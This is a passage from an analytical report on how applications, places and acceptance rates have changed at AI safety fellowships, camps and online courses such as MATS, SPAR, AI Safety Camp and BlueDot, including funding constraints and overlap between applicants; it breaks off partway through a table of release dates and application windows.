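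The change of process in 2026 makes the recent figures even less certain. If the same share of people had finished under the old process as in summer 2025, about 64%, the comparable count for summer 2026 would be around 1,410. Growth since summer 2023 would fall from 1.69 to 1.45 times a year, and growth since summer 2024 from 1.37 to 1.09. This correction is rough, because nobody knows how many would have finished. Even with it, the count has at least tripled since 2023, but growth since 2024 could be anything from modest to rapid.

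Applications for summer 2024 closed in April and applications for summer 2026 closed in January, so the deadlines were 21 months apart rather than 24. Correcting for this raises the published growth rate from 1.37 to 1.42 times a year. The 48% rise between the last two winters may be the best single estimate of recent growth because it doesn't depend on the 2026 count, although MATS had already centralized part of its review by the second winter.

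### Places grew more slowly

From summer 2023 to summer 2026, MATS doubled its research places from 60 to 120, while recorded applications increased by a factor of 4.8. An applicant's average chance of a place therefore fell from 13.0% to 5.4%. Using the corrected count of 1,410, applications roughly tripled and the chance fell to 8.5%.

Since summer 2024, places at MATS have risen by a third, from about 90 to 120. Recorded applications rose by 87%, but the corrected figure is 19%. On that figure, places grew faster than applications and MATS became slightly easier to enter. Much of the fall in the recorded acceptance rate over the last two years may be due to a shorter first application form.

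Yearly totals avoid the seasonal problem. The two cohorts that did their research in 2024 drew 1,613 applications for about 150 places, and the 2025 cohorts drew 2,332 for about 180. Applications rose by 45% and places by about 20%, which is the clearest recent evidence that applications were growing faster than places. Neither figure involves the 2026 process. The winter and summer cohorts of 2026 drew another 3,506 applications for roughly 200 places, and these totals exclude the autumn cohort.

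Places have also grown unevenly. Cohorts stayed at about 60 scholars for three rounds, from winter 2022–23 to winter 2023–24, then rose to between 80 and 100, and later to 120. Prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 asked MATS for 223 scholars when it expected to take 80, so a shortage of willing mentors does not explain the size of that cohort.

After the pilot, places at MATS grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, from 31 in summer 2022 to 120 in summer 2026. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that MATS had been doubling every year throughout its history, but growth in places comes close to that rate only when measured from the pilot's five participants. He may have meant staff, since he made the remark while listing how quickly AI safety teams were expanding.

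The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, from seven in summer 2022 to a planned 100 in summer 2026. There were more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022, four in summer 2023 and 1.7 in summer 2025, and 1.2 are planned for summer 2026. Mentors from Anthropic, for example, share a single application and often supervise projects together, so the later ratios don't mean that each mentor works alone with one fellow. A cohort with twice as many mentors may therefore offer far less than twice the supervision.

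Mentors' ratings give no sign that MATS admitted better fellows when it had more applicants and a lower acceptance rate. In the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows rated as high quality stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. Mentors may have expected more of later cohorts, which would hide an improvement.

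## Do other selective fellowships show the same pattern?

Several other fellowships appear to be at least as hard to get into as MATS, which planned places for about 5% of its recorded applicants in summer 2026. It is less certain whether they have become harder to get into. Among the other selective, mentored programs, only SPAR and ERA have acceptance rates available for both 2023 and a recent round, and ERA's recent rate is hearsay.

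### Before ChatGPT

Some of today's fellowships grew out of summer programs on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) that covered AI among other subjects. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), where MATS began, each ran one. A Cambridge program became ERA. The Swiss program CHERI became Pivotal (Pivotal Research, 2024), which held its 2024 fellowship in London.

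There are no known application counts from 2020 to 2022 for any of the four. SERI's would be hard to compare across years anyway, because its rules on who could apply kept changing. In 2020 only Stanford students could apply. In 2021 SERI opened its online program to applicants worldwide (SERI, *Summer Research Internship*, 2021), while FHI was not running its own fellowship. Some people who would have applied to FHI presumably applied to SERI instead, so a jump in SERI's applications that year would not have shown that more people were interested. In 2022 SERI held the fellowship in Berkeley and restricted international applicants to a remote version (SERI, 2022).

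Funding for the program also grew. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021) records $210,000 for stipends, and Open Philanthropy later recommended another $400,000. Without counts of applicants or fellows, it is unclear whether the larger grant followed a rise in interest or preceded it. The only figure for SERI's applications was disclosed accidentally, in a system notice on Stanford's (2026) listing for that summer's program. The notice warns that archiving the listing would also archive 164 active applications.

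Programs may already have been turning many people away. A mentor in SERI's 2021 program advised readers to look at other programs too, because people usually had to apply to many to get into one. Some applications also took considerable effort. Shiralkar, who founded the Cambridge program, said its 2022 form was meant to help applicants explore the field and organize their thoughts, as well as to assess them. Such a form probably put off some people who would have filled in a shorter one.

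Two funders of academic research published application counts. Open Philanthropy chose ten people from more than 380 applicants (about 2.6%) for its 2020 AI fellowship. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, received almost 100 applications for its first PhD and postdoctoral fellowships (Gilgallon 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). These awards support university researchers and do not train newcomers under a mentor. Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid about $230,000 per person over five years, which many machine learning students would want regardless of their views on AI risk. Its low acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of demand for generous research funding than of demand for AI safety training.

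The programs closest to today's fellowships were much easier to get into. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. SPAR, which Kairos now runs, started as a student program at Berkeley in early 2023 and accepted 38 of its first 96 applicants. Its deadline was January 25, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. SPAR accepted half of the 34 applicants from Berkeley and a third of the 62 from elsewhere, whose applications the mentors saw later.

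Those 96 applications probably understate how many people would have liked to take part. The organizers started planning only about a month before the semester, had little time to advertise, and gave students roughly a week to apply. One organizer had expected three to five projects, but they ended up with about a dozen.

### The record since 2023

The table gives the figures available for the other selective fellowships. "Places" means the number of people admitted or taking part, or the number planned if the program had only announced a plan. Dashes mark missing data.

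| Program and round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2023 | 96 | 38 | 39.6% |
| ERA, summer 2023 | 631, from 556 people | 31 | 4.9% of applications, 5.6% of people |
| Pivotal, 2024 | – | 15 | – |
| Pivotal, 2025 | – | 38 | – |
| ARENA 5.0 | – | 28 | – |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | – | 27 | – |
| ARENA 7.0 | – | 29 | – |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | – | Over 200 (planned) | 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects a person applied to |
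| ERA, winter 2026 | – | – | About 1% (hearsay) |
| GovAI UK, winter 2026 | – | 36 | – |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | – | About 25 (planned) | About 3% (typical) |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | – | Over 200 | – |

**SPAR**'s acceptance rate shows the clearest fall. In autumn 2025, 33% of applicants to six to ten projects got into one, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, so even the most persistent applicants had worse odds than the average applicant in spring 2023. The blogger yeedrag, who got in that autumn, put the overall acceptance rate at around 18%.

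The acceptance rate fell even though the program expanded greatly. SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 people for more than 80 projects that autumn, at least five times as many people as in the first round. At an 18% acceptance rate, 200 places would mean about 1,100 applicants, 11 or 12 times as many as in the first round. In an undated forum comment, SPAR corrected someone's figure for applications to 1,500 but didn't specify the round. If it was autumn 2025, an 18% acceptance rate would mean 270 people, which is consistent with the plan to accept over 200.

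SPAR's average rate also hides large differences between projects. The most popular project that autumn drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. If each had two or three places, about the average, the odds would be around 1% for the most popular project and 50% for the least popular. SPAR says mentors often have more strong applicants than places, but that can hardly be true of every project.

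**ERA** is the best-documented program apart from MATS, though only for one year. Applications were open by March 24, 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release (Futerman, *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship*, 2023). Of the 631 applications, 294 were for the two AI tracks, technical research and governance. The rest were for subjects such as biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) reports that the program interviewed 80 people and admitted 31.

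ERA planned for about 20 fellows but took 50% more because the applications were so good, and it made room by letting some people take part remotely. A cohort can therefore grow in response to applications, which makes it harder to test whether interest or capacity changed first.

The 1% rate for ERA in winter 2026 comes from yeedrag, who believed that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final interview and 1% received an offer. If ERA still had about 31 places, a 1% rate would mean some 3,100 applicants, more than twice as many as MATS had that winter, so ERA's cohort may have been smaller or the rumor may have been wrong. yeedrag had also heard that MATS accepted 8% that winter, but MATS's own figures suggest about 6%.

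Even a rate of 3% would be lower than in 2023, but part of the drop could be because the application became quicker to complete. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on the 2023 form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. yeedrag finished the later form in two hours, using answers already polished for MATS.

**ARENA**, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, has hardly grown. It had 28 participants in ARENA 5.0, 27 in ARENA 6.0 and 29 in the next round, which ARENA describes as by far its most competitive for applications. Since the number of places barely changed, the acceptance rate must have fallen. Participants don't have research mentors, so a shortage of mentors can't explain why the course stayed the same size.

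### Did capacity keep up with interest?

In an online discussion of the odds of getting into Pivotal, a prospective applicant said these fellowships seemed to be getting more competitive every year. A commenter, apparently from Pivotal, disagreed. They guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed roughly constant for about two years because capacity had grown with interest, citing Pivotal's growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. They also guessed that the standard needed to get in had stayed about the same, though the best fellows had probably become more exceptional.

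The example shows that Pivotal expanded, but without application counts for both years, we can't tell whether its acceptance rate held steady. At the time of the discussion, Pivotal expected to accept about 3.5% of applicants. For the summer 2026 round, Pivotal Research (2026) described a rate of around 3% as typical and put similar programs between 1% and 5%. The 3.5% and 3% figures are close, but neither is for 2024.

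Much of Pivotal's growth also seems to have come from running the fellowship more often. The 15 fellows in 2024 were a single summer cohort, and Pivotal Research held its next fellowship early in 2025. By spring 2026 it had completed seven cohorts, so the 38 places in 2025 were probably split between two cohorts of about 19. If so, applications per round needed to rise by only about a quarter to keep the acceptance rate the same, and the large yearly increase in places is compatible with fairly modest growth in interest.

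Since 2023, a falling rate fits more programs than a constant one. The rate fell at MATS and SPAR, and probably at ERA. But the reply was about the previous two years, and the evidence for a fall in that period is weaker. Much of the fall at MATS had happened by summer 2024, and the change in its application form could explain most of the rest. SPAR's fall could have happened at any time between early 2023 and autumn 2025.

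SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 a year later. If it placed as many people per project as before, its places nearly tripled, and applications would have had to do the same to keep the acceptance rate constant. SPAR may even have become easier to enter in that period. ARENA is the clearest counterexample to the view that acceptance rates have stayed constant, because its places hardly changed while applications reached a record.

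The guess about standards is harder to check. ARENA's most competitive round had one current undergraduate, down from four in the previous round. PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary research fellowship, also reported more senior fellows in 2024 and credited them with more sophisticated research. The bar may have risen, but the programs may also prefer older applicants or attract more of them. At MATS, mentors' ratings of their fellows stayed flat from summer 2024 onward, which fits the reply better than the guess.

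Even if the reply is right about acceptance rates, more people are being turned away. At a constant 3.5% acceptance rate, 15 places imply about 430 applications and 415 rejections, while 38 places imply about 1,090 applications and 1,050 rejections. If the same share of those rejected were good enough to admit, the number of good applicants turned away would have grown 2.5-fold.

### New programs and repeat applications

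New programs have attracted many applicants right away. Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. According to Jacob's *Lateral Workshop Applications*, the organizers expanded the program and still had to reject some top candidates for lack of room. The open research group EleutherAI expected around 100 applications for a summer program of AI research projects and received more than 500 in two weeks. It accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end.

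Those counts show that many people will apply to new programs, but many of them may already have been applying elsewhere. Lateral's focus on experienced professionals probably brought in some people whom student-oriented programs had missed. EleutherAI's program covered AI research more widely, so some of its applicants may not have been interested in safety.

Programs were drawing on the same people as early as 2023. That year, ERA forwarded some candidates to CHERI, MATS and XLab (a summer program at the University of Chicago). Some of ERA's applicants also had competing offers with short deadlines. Within ERA itself, there were 13% more applications than applicants because some people applied in more than one subject.

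Overlap changes what an acceptance rate means. For a group of programs taken together,

share of people who get a place = acceptance rate × applications per person

as long as nobody takes two places. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two fellowships with 50 places each. The fellowships receive 2,000 applications between them and each accepts 5%, but 10% of the people get in. Then a third fellowship opens with another 50 places, and the same 1,000 people apply to all three.

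| | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate | Share of people who get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fellowships | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| Three fellowships | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 15% |

Applications have risen by half, but the number of applicants has not changed. Comparing the acceptance rates would suggest that interest had grown as fast as capacity, when only capacity had grown. A constant acceptance rate at each program, interpreted in the reply about Pivotal as a sign that capacity had kept pace, could therefore mean that people's chances of getting into at least one program have improved.

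Acceptance rates can fall even when the number of people applying and the number of places stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly between two fellowships with 50 places each. Both fellowships can accept 10% of their applicants. If everyone applies to both, each receives 1,000 applications and the rate drops to 5%. This may explain part of the fall at MATS, SPAR and ERA. More programs to choose from, reusable answers and advice to apply widely all encourage people to send more applications. Nobody has measured how many the average person sends, so the size of this effect is unknown.

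The overlap also affects who gets the places. Two of yeedrag's three offers were for the same season, one from ERA and one from Astra, the fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation. yeedrag accepted Astra's offer and turned down a final interview at LASR Labs, a London research program, which left the ERA place and a chance at LASR Labs to other candidates.

### Large fellowships without application counts

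Some of the most attractive fellowships publish how many people they took but not how many applied. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 35% of whom went on to work there full time. It accepts applications on a rolling basis, so even if an applicant count were available, it would be hard to match to a cohort. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows in AI governance and their projects, but not the number of applicants. The table omits LASR Labs, PIBBSS and Astra because comparable figures for applications and places are missing. LASR Labs' call for winter 2027 describes teams of three or four but gives no acceptance rate.

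These gaps probably make the field look smaller and more selective than it is. Anthropic has taken in more people in under two years than Pivotal did in its first seven cohorts, which produced 129 alumni. A total that covers only programs with application counts would exclude all of Anthropic's places and a good part of the recent growth in capacity. It would also exclude Anthropic's applications, which may be very numerous because the program pays its fellows, offers mentors from a leading AI company and often leads to a job. Many of these applications probably come from people who also apply to MATS or Astra.

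Programs also choose when to discuss their numbers. EleutherAI described receiving far more applications than it expected, Lateral and ERA were pleased with the quality of theirs, and ARENA mentioned its applications in a record round. A program whose applications had halved would have less reason to report it. The published counts are therefore likely to exaggerate how consistently interest has grown, and they provide very little information about programs that struggled to fill their places.

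## What happened in programs that could expand cheaply?

An extra fellow at MATS costs more than $40,000 in stipend and computing, so MATS cannot simply admit more people when more apply. An extra place on an online course or in an unpaid camp costs a few hundred pounds or dollars. If cost keeps the paid fellowships small, these cheaper programs should be less limited by it. Their intake should rise with applications, and their acceptance rates should stay about the same.

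SPAR partly fits this expectation. It accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* points out that a program can grow more easily if it is remote, pays no stipends and takes part-timers. But SPAR rejects most of its applicants. AI Safety Camp and BlueDot have longer records, and intake did not simply follow interest at either.

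### AI Safety Camp since 2018

AI Safety Camp has kept figures on its editions since the first, which brought 20 people to Gran Canaria in April 2018. From the eighth edition on, the "joined" column excludes project leaders, because they applied separately. The project count for 2026 comes from an outside list of events, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. Dashes mark missing data.

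| Edition | Applicants | Accepted | Joined | Project leads admitted | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2018 | 31 | 27 | 20 | – | 5 |
| 2, October 2018 | 57 | 37 | 27 | – | 10 |
| 3, spring 2019 | 69 | 40 | 28 | – | 9 |
| 4, May 2020 | 36 | 32 | 24 | – | 6 |
| 5, from January 2021 | 39 | 23 | 22 | – | 12 |
| 6, from January 2022 | 229 | 49 | 45 | – | 13 |
| 7, October 2022 | Invitation only | 12 | 11 | – | 3 |
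| 8, from January 2023 | 219 | 81 | 65 | 14 of 22 | 16 |
| 9, from January 2024 | 240 | 156 | 122 | 24 of 40 | 29 |
| 10, from January 2025 | 418 | 173 | 156 | 31 of 51 | 31 |
| 11, from January 2026 | – | – | – | – | 27 |

The organizers counted 251 participants in 74 teams across the first eight editions. The teams in the table also add up to 74. The participants add up to 242, or 256 with the eighth edition's project leads, so the total depends slightly on who is counted.

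The same problem probably explains the two different figures for the ninth edition. Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, who signs his forum posts with his first name, ran it by themselves. Soon after it began, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, counted 130 participants. After it ended, the organizers gave the number as 159, the most of any edition up to then. The difference of 29 matches the number of projects for which the camp had invited applications, so the first figure probably covers only team members and the second adds a lead for each project. The camp's record supports this, as it lists 122 team members and mentions four late applicants who also joined.

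None of AI Safety Camp's first five editions drew more than 69 applicants. Applications then rose from 39 for the fifth edition to 229 for the sixth, which started ten months before the release of ChatGPT. By then, mentors had begun proposing the topics, the camp had received grants of $85,000 and $35,000 in 2021, and a new online course had just introduced 168 people to AI safety. Any of these changes could have attracted applicants, and one edition is not enough to separate their effects.

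Over the next two years, intake grew while applications stayed almost flat. The three open editions from 2022 to 2024 drew 229, 219 and 240 applicants, and the number who joined a team rose from 45 to 65 to 122. Between the sixth and ninth editions, the number of team members grew by a factor of 2.7. Under the formula for splitting growth, this is the product of a 1.05-fold increase in applications and a 2.6-fold increase in the admission rate.

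AI Safety Camp had grown fast while applications were flat, but in 2025 applications rose by 74%, from 240 to 418, while the number of team members rose by only 28%. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* gives slightly different figures, 405 applications and a rise of 65%, apparently because it includes five late applicants in the earlier total.

Applications also measure only part of the interest in such a program. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay by an independent researcher who interviewed participants, guesses that 10% to 20% of the people who wanted to try alignment research had the time and motivation to apply to the camp. The essay concludes that more than 2,000 people wanted to try it, but 229 applicants and those percentages imply a range of about 1,100 to 2,300. No survey supports the percentages.

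### Project leads instead of mentors

The growth up to 2024 came with a change in who ran the projects. In the sixth edition, mentors chose the topics. From the eighth edition on, project leads chose them and also recruited the teams.

Linsefors gave the reasons in a discussion under her post with Remmelt. She said that MATS draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people and has to make the most of their time, while AI Safety Camp takes unknown leads who give their time in exchange for help with their projects. A lead has to write a project plan and then work on the project with the team. Linsefors argued that this is much easier than mentoring someone in general, and that the leads' own work largely makes up for their lack of experience.

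The camp may not have lost much by giving up mentors. In interviews for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, participants in the early editions said their mentors had been of surprisingly little value, because most put in few hours and left the decisions to the team. But those editions mostly gave teams a list of people they could contact, so the interviews are weak evidence about the value of the close supervision that a MATS fellow gets.

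Replacing mentors let the camp run more than twice as many teams, but supervision was still limited because someone had to read each proposal and help the applicant improve it. The organizers, of whom there were only two in 2024, considered this feedback the biggest bottleneck in their system. The number of would-be leads rose from 22 to 51 over three editions, and the camp accepted about 60% of them each time. It could probably have found more leads by accepting weaker plans, but some donors already thought its bar for projects was too low.

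### Why a cheap camp nearly closed

The ninth edition was the camp's largest so far, and its organizers ran it without pay. Part of the camp's money had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The camp froze $255,000 in case it had to pay the money back. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave.

The camp still had $99,000, but the donor had earmarked it for stipends. So the camp paid participants in its ninth edition $93,600 while Ellen and Linsefors lived on their savings. That edition's only other recorded cost was $160, apparently for a software subscription.

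By January 2024 those savings were running out. Donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund had offered $7,000, which the site would return unless the total reached $28,000. Remmelt and Linsefors warned that missing the threshold would probably end the camp, since a program is hard to restart once its organizers have moved on. They raised enough for a tenth edition, including $65,500 on Manifund, and were asking for money again a year later. Ellen then published a price list for the eleventh:

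| Donations | Projects | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | Support for separate projects, without a full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 | Two organizers, with help from about $21,000 left over from earlier editions |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member |

The step from 25 to 35 projects, at $3,000 per extra project, is the best guide to what an extra place costs. A project in the tenth edition had about six people, including its lead, so each extra place costs roughly $500, a small fraction of the cost at MATS. Stipends make up about three-quarters of the largest budget. Ellen expected the stipends to keep people working on their projects, which would free the organizers to host five more projects.

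The appeal raised $45,115, enough for slightly more than 25 projects according to the price list, and the eleventh edition had 27. That was four fewer than the year before, although applications had just risen by at least 65% and Ellen had projected enough demand for 40. The drop may have had other causes, since Linsefors, who had handled most of the projects in earlier editions, took a break from organizing, and the number of good proposals that year is unknown. But the number of projects matches the money raised closely enough that funding is the most likely explanation.

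Lack of money therefore limited the camp even at $500 a place, but only after a delay. Volunteers can cover a shortage for a year by working unpaid, so the camp was able to grow fastest when it had the least money. The 2024 intake depended on two people being willing to do this once, so it overstates the intake the camp could afford to repeat.

Low cost also did little to persuade funders who doubted the projects. Oliver Habryka had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that had supported it before. In a comment reproduced under Remmelt and Linsefors' post, he wrote that almost none of the research leads or directions excited him, and that he thought the leads were much weaker than in past years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but recommended against a grant. The change that had let the camp grow without senior mentors was one of the reasons it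 lost funding.

Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp should not expect to attract the best people. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average. But she argued that a lower bar admits people whom MATS wrongly rejects, and noted that some participants had gone on to MATS. She thought that dismissing the camp required believing both that only top talent matters and that MATS never overlooks any of it.

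A funder's simplest reason for refusing is that the same money might do more elsewhere. A preliminary estimate by Arb Research put the camp's cost at $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher. That would be cheaper than a single summer place at MATS, but the camp commissioned the estimate, and it does not measure how good the researchers are.

### Online courses

The course that became BlueDot's main product began at Cambridge as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Ten leaders of local groups tried it out in early 2021. That summer the organizers opened it to everyone, expecting about 50 applications. They received 268 and accepted 168. They suspected lockdowns had made people unusually keen on online programs.

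Later figures come mainly from three of BlueDot Impact's own publications: *2022 AI alignment course impact*, *Case for support 2024-2026* and *About us*. The figures differ slightly between them.

| Period | Applications | People admitted or trained | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 268 | 168 | 63% |
| 2022, alignment course | 450 | 342 offers | 76% |
| 2023, all courses | – | 800 or 900 | – |
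| 2024, all courses | – | About 2,500 to 3,500 | – |
| Early 2025, alignment course | – | – | 28% |
| Early 2025, governance course | – | – | 47% |
| Total from 2022 to 2026 | – | Over 10,000 | – |

The 2024 figure is a range because BlueDot lists 3,500 people beside that year without saying whether they all took a course in 2024 or whether the number is a running total. A separate figure of about 2,500 participants for the year suggests it is a running total. Enrolment therefore grew by a factor of 2.8 to 4.4 from 2023 to 2024, much faster than at any paid fellowship with published counts.

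BlueDot's enrolment may have kept growing quickly in 2025 and 2026, or it may have leveled off. Subtracting the earlier years from 10,000 leaves about 5,200 to 6,500 people for those two years together, or more if BlueDot has gone well past 10,000. It had expected to train about 5,000 in 2025 alone.

In 2022, BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators to lead discussions and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. It called the shortage a significant barrier to growth. Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating applications, and another spent three months on logistics. BlueDot later hired facilitators who each led five to ten groups, and it automated most of the administration. The cost per student was about £440 in 2022 and £1,200 in 2023, and BlueDot expected it to fall to £550 in 2024.

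BlueDot's alignment course became surprisingly selective given its low costs. BlueDot made offers to 76% of applicants in 2022 but accepted 28% in early 2025. If the two rates are comparable, applications per place rose 2.7-fold.

Money and facilitators probably do not explain all of this. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. It was also most interested in particular kinds of people, mainly experienced professionals from outside the field, and it had begun to advertise widely. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot paid £76 in LinkedIn advertising for each application and £228 for each one it accepted, which means it turned away two out of three people who applied through those advertisements. Reddit advertising cost £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants.

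A low acceptance rate at a course that costs £550 per person is therefore probably due more to admission standards than to a lack of places. Some of the people BlueDot turned away may still have been suitable. Its staff have acknowledged rejecting people they were excited about after speaking to them, often because those people write poor applications. They have also accepted people on a third or fourth attempt, after the applicants had improved.

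### How fast did BlueDot's applications grow?

In September 2025, Kidd reported that BlueDot's applications were rising by a factor of 4.7 a year. Two days earlier, he had reported that MATS applications were rising by 70% a year. He attributed the BlueDot figure to Josh Landes of BlueDot, so it is the organization's own figure, relayed by the head of another program. Kidd gave no dates, courses or application counts with it.

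Two years of growth at that rate would turn the 450 applications of 2022 into about 9,900 in 2024. If 2,500 to 3,500 of those applicants got in, the acceptance rate would be 25% to 35%. That is close to the 28% for the alignment course a few months later, so the growth figure could be right for 2022 to 2024. A third year at the same rate would mean about 47,000 applications in 2025. Unless BlueDot has trained many more than 10,000 people, it would then have had to reject at least six out of seven applicants, so either its acceptance rate fell sharply again or the growth did not last.

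The figure may also reflect a change in how often people could apply. BlueDot used to run a given course about every three months. In 2025 it introduced monthly courses and a five-day introduction that ran almost weekly and accepted 60% to 70% of applicants. More frequent rounds can raise the yearly count even when fewer people apply to each one. Some of the increase would come from new applicants who would otherwise have missed a deadline and forgotten about the course, and some from people who took the short introduction and then applied again for a longer course.

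The factors of 1.7 for MATS and 4.7 for BlueDot therefore measure different things. The MATS figure compares cohorts of a program that ran twice a year throughout. BlueDot's probably reflects more interest, more advertising, more courses and more frequent deadlines.

### University groups

University reading groups need even less money than BlueDot. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run courses, had served about 400 people by early 2025 for little more than the price of a Zoom subscription.

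AI safety student groups have published few figures. Multi-year counts are missing for the groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and for Kairos-supported groups as a whole. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* cites the "recent growth" of AI safety student groups as a reason for MATS to advertise to them in 2023, but gives no numbers.

Even a total for all groups would need care, because it can grow in two ways:

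total participants = number of groups × average participants per group

If the number of groups rises from 20 to 40 and each has 30 members, participation doubles even though no existing group has grown. Students at the 20 new campuses may have been just as interested the year before but had no group to join. Many universities still have no group, so participation could grow much further this way. That growth would mostly reflect the supply of organizers and of money from funders such as Kairos.

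Growth in applications at groups that existed in both years being compared is better evidence of rising interest than growth in the total, which can also come from new groups. Applications are a better measure than members because the number of facilitators limits how many students a group can take.

Courses run by local groups also share applicants with BlueDot. A Hungarian group's online course has taken people whom BlueDot had rejected or who had missed its deadline. When a new local group opens, some of the people who enrol may therefore already be counted among BlueDot's applicants.

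### How many people finish?

Signing up for a free course takes little commitment, so enrolments are weaker evidence of interest than the same number of people starting a full-time fellowship. Completion figures partly correct for this, but each program defines completion differently.

| Program and round | What counts as completion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | Attending at least three-quarters of discussions | 71% |
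| BlueDot alignment course, February 2023 | Submitting a project | 17% |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Attending session 8 | 71% |
| The same round | Submitting a project | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Attending session 8 | 67% |
| The same round | Submitting a project | 50% |
| AI Safety Collab, rounds before summer 2025 | Completing the course | 63% |
| AI Safety Camp, ninth edition | Team members still taking part at the end | 89% |

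The AI Safety Collab figure comes from *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open*, an invitation to local groups that does not define completion. BlueDot can only guess at attendance for the 2022 course because many facilitators did not report it.

The ninth AI Safety Camp and the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course kept about the same share of the people they accepted. The camp accepted 156 team members, of whom 122 joined and 108 (69% of those accepted) were still there at the end. The course kept 71%. The camp seems to keep far more of its people than the courses do if the count starts with those who joined, because most of its losses came before it began. The camp asks for ten hours a week over three months, while the course took about three and a half hours a week for seven weeks, so people who were too busy for the camp may have realized it sooner.

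The share of BlueDot's participants who submitted a project nearly tripled between February 2023 and June 2024, while enrolment was growing fast. The share would probably have fallen if the new participants had been less committed. Jones suggests that changes to the course helped. BlueDot kept people in the same group for the project phase, gave them templates and asked them to set weekly goals. Better support could have hidden a decline in commitment, so the rise does not prove that later participants were more committed.

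Participants' later work is a stricter test than completion. BlueDot Impact's 2022 course was free and online, and it accepted 76% of applicants. Of the 342 people offered a place, 18 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were doing so roughly full time by 2024. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it, and BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. About a third of those offered a place were thus serious enough to change careers within two years.

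## Did applications rise after major AI releases?

MATS received nearly five times as many applications for summer 2026 as for summer 2023, its first round after ChatGPT's release. But its biggest measured rise came more than a year after GPT-4, and applications grew no faster in rounds that closed within weeks of a major release than in other rounds. With so few counts available, a large effect could go undetected.

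Economists often test whether an event changed something with an event study. They use the trend before the event to predict what would have happened without it, then compare the prediction with what did happen:

effect of the event = actual count ÷ expected count

Suppose an online course gets 100 sign-ups in January, 110 in February and 121 in March. Sign-ups are growing by 10% a month, so the trend predicts 133 for April. If a famous AI model comes out on April 1 and 200 people sign up that month, the effect is 200 ÷ 133, or about 1.5. Comparing April with March alone would give 1.65, which includes growth that was already under way.

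The method needs several counts from before the event to establish the trend and the normal variation around it. The counts should also be close together, so that few other events fall between them. Share prices suit the method well because they exist for every trading day. MATS produces one or two counts a year, and its only figure from before ChatGPT is an estimate of about 94 applicants for summer 2022. A single figure can't establish a trend, so there is no prediction to compare with the 461 applications of spring 2023.

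Programs with widely spaced application windows can also miss a short burst of interest. If a release doubles interest for a month, a program accepting applications that month may get twice as many. A program that takes applications all year gets about 8% more over the year, and one that opens three months later gets extra applications only from people who are still interested.

### Application windows and release dates

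Some application windows happened to open close to a release. MATS (2023) opened its summer 2023 round 25 days after GPT-4 came out, and MATS (2024) opened its winter 2024–25 round the day before o1-preview. AI Safety Camp follows a fixed calendar regardless of releases, with applications from team members scheduled for November (*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*).

The introductory course that BlueDot now runs had application deadlines before and after ChatGPT's release. EA Cambridge's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) gives a deadline of December 15, 2021, and the 450 applications BlueDot reports for its 2022 course probably arrived by then. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* gives a deadline of January 5, 2023, five weeks after the release.

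The table puts these and other known windows in order, with the milestones in bold. Dashes mark missing counts.

| Date | Release or application window | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 15, 2021 | BlueDot alignment course | 450 (probably) |
| Until May 22, 2022 | MATS, summer 2022 | About 94 (estimate) |
| Until October 24, 2022 | MATS, winter 2022–23 | – |
| **November 30, 2022** | **ChatGPT** | |
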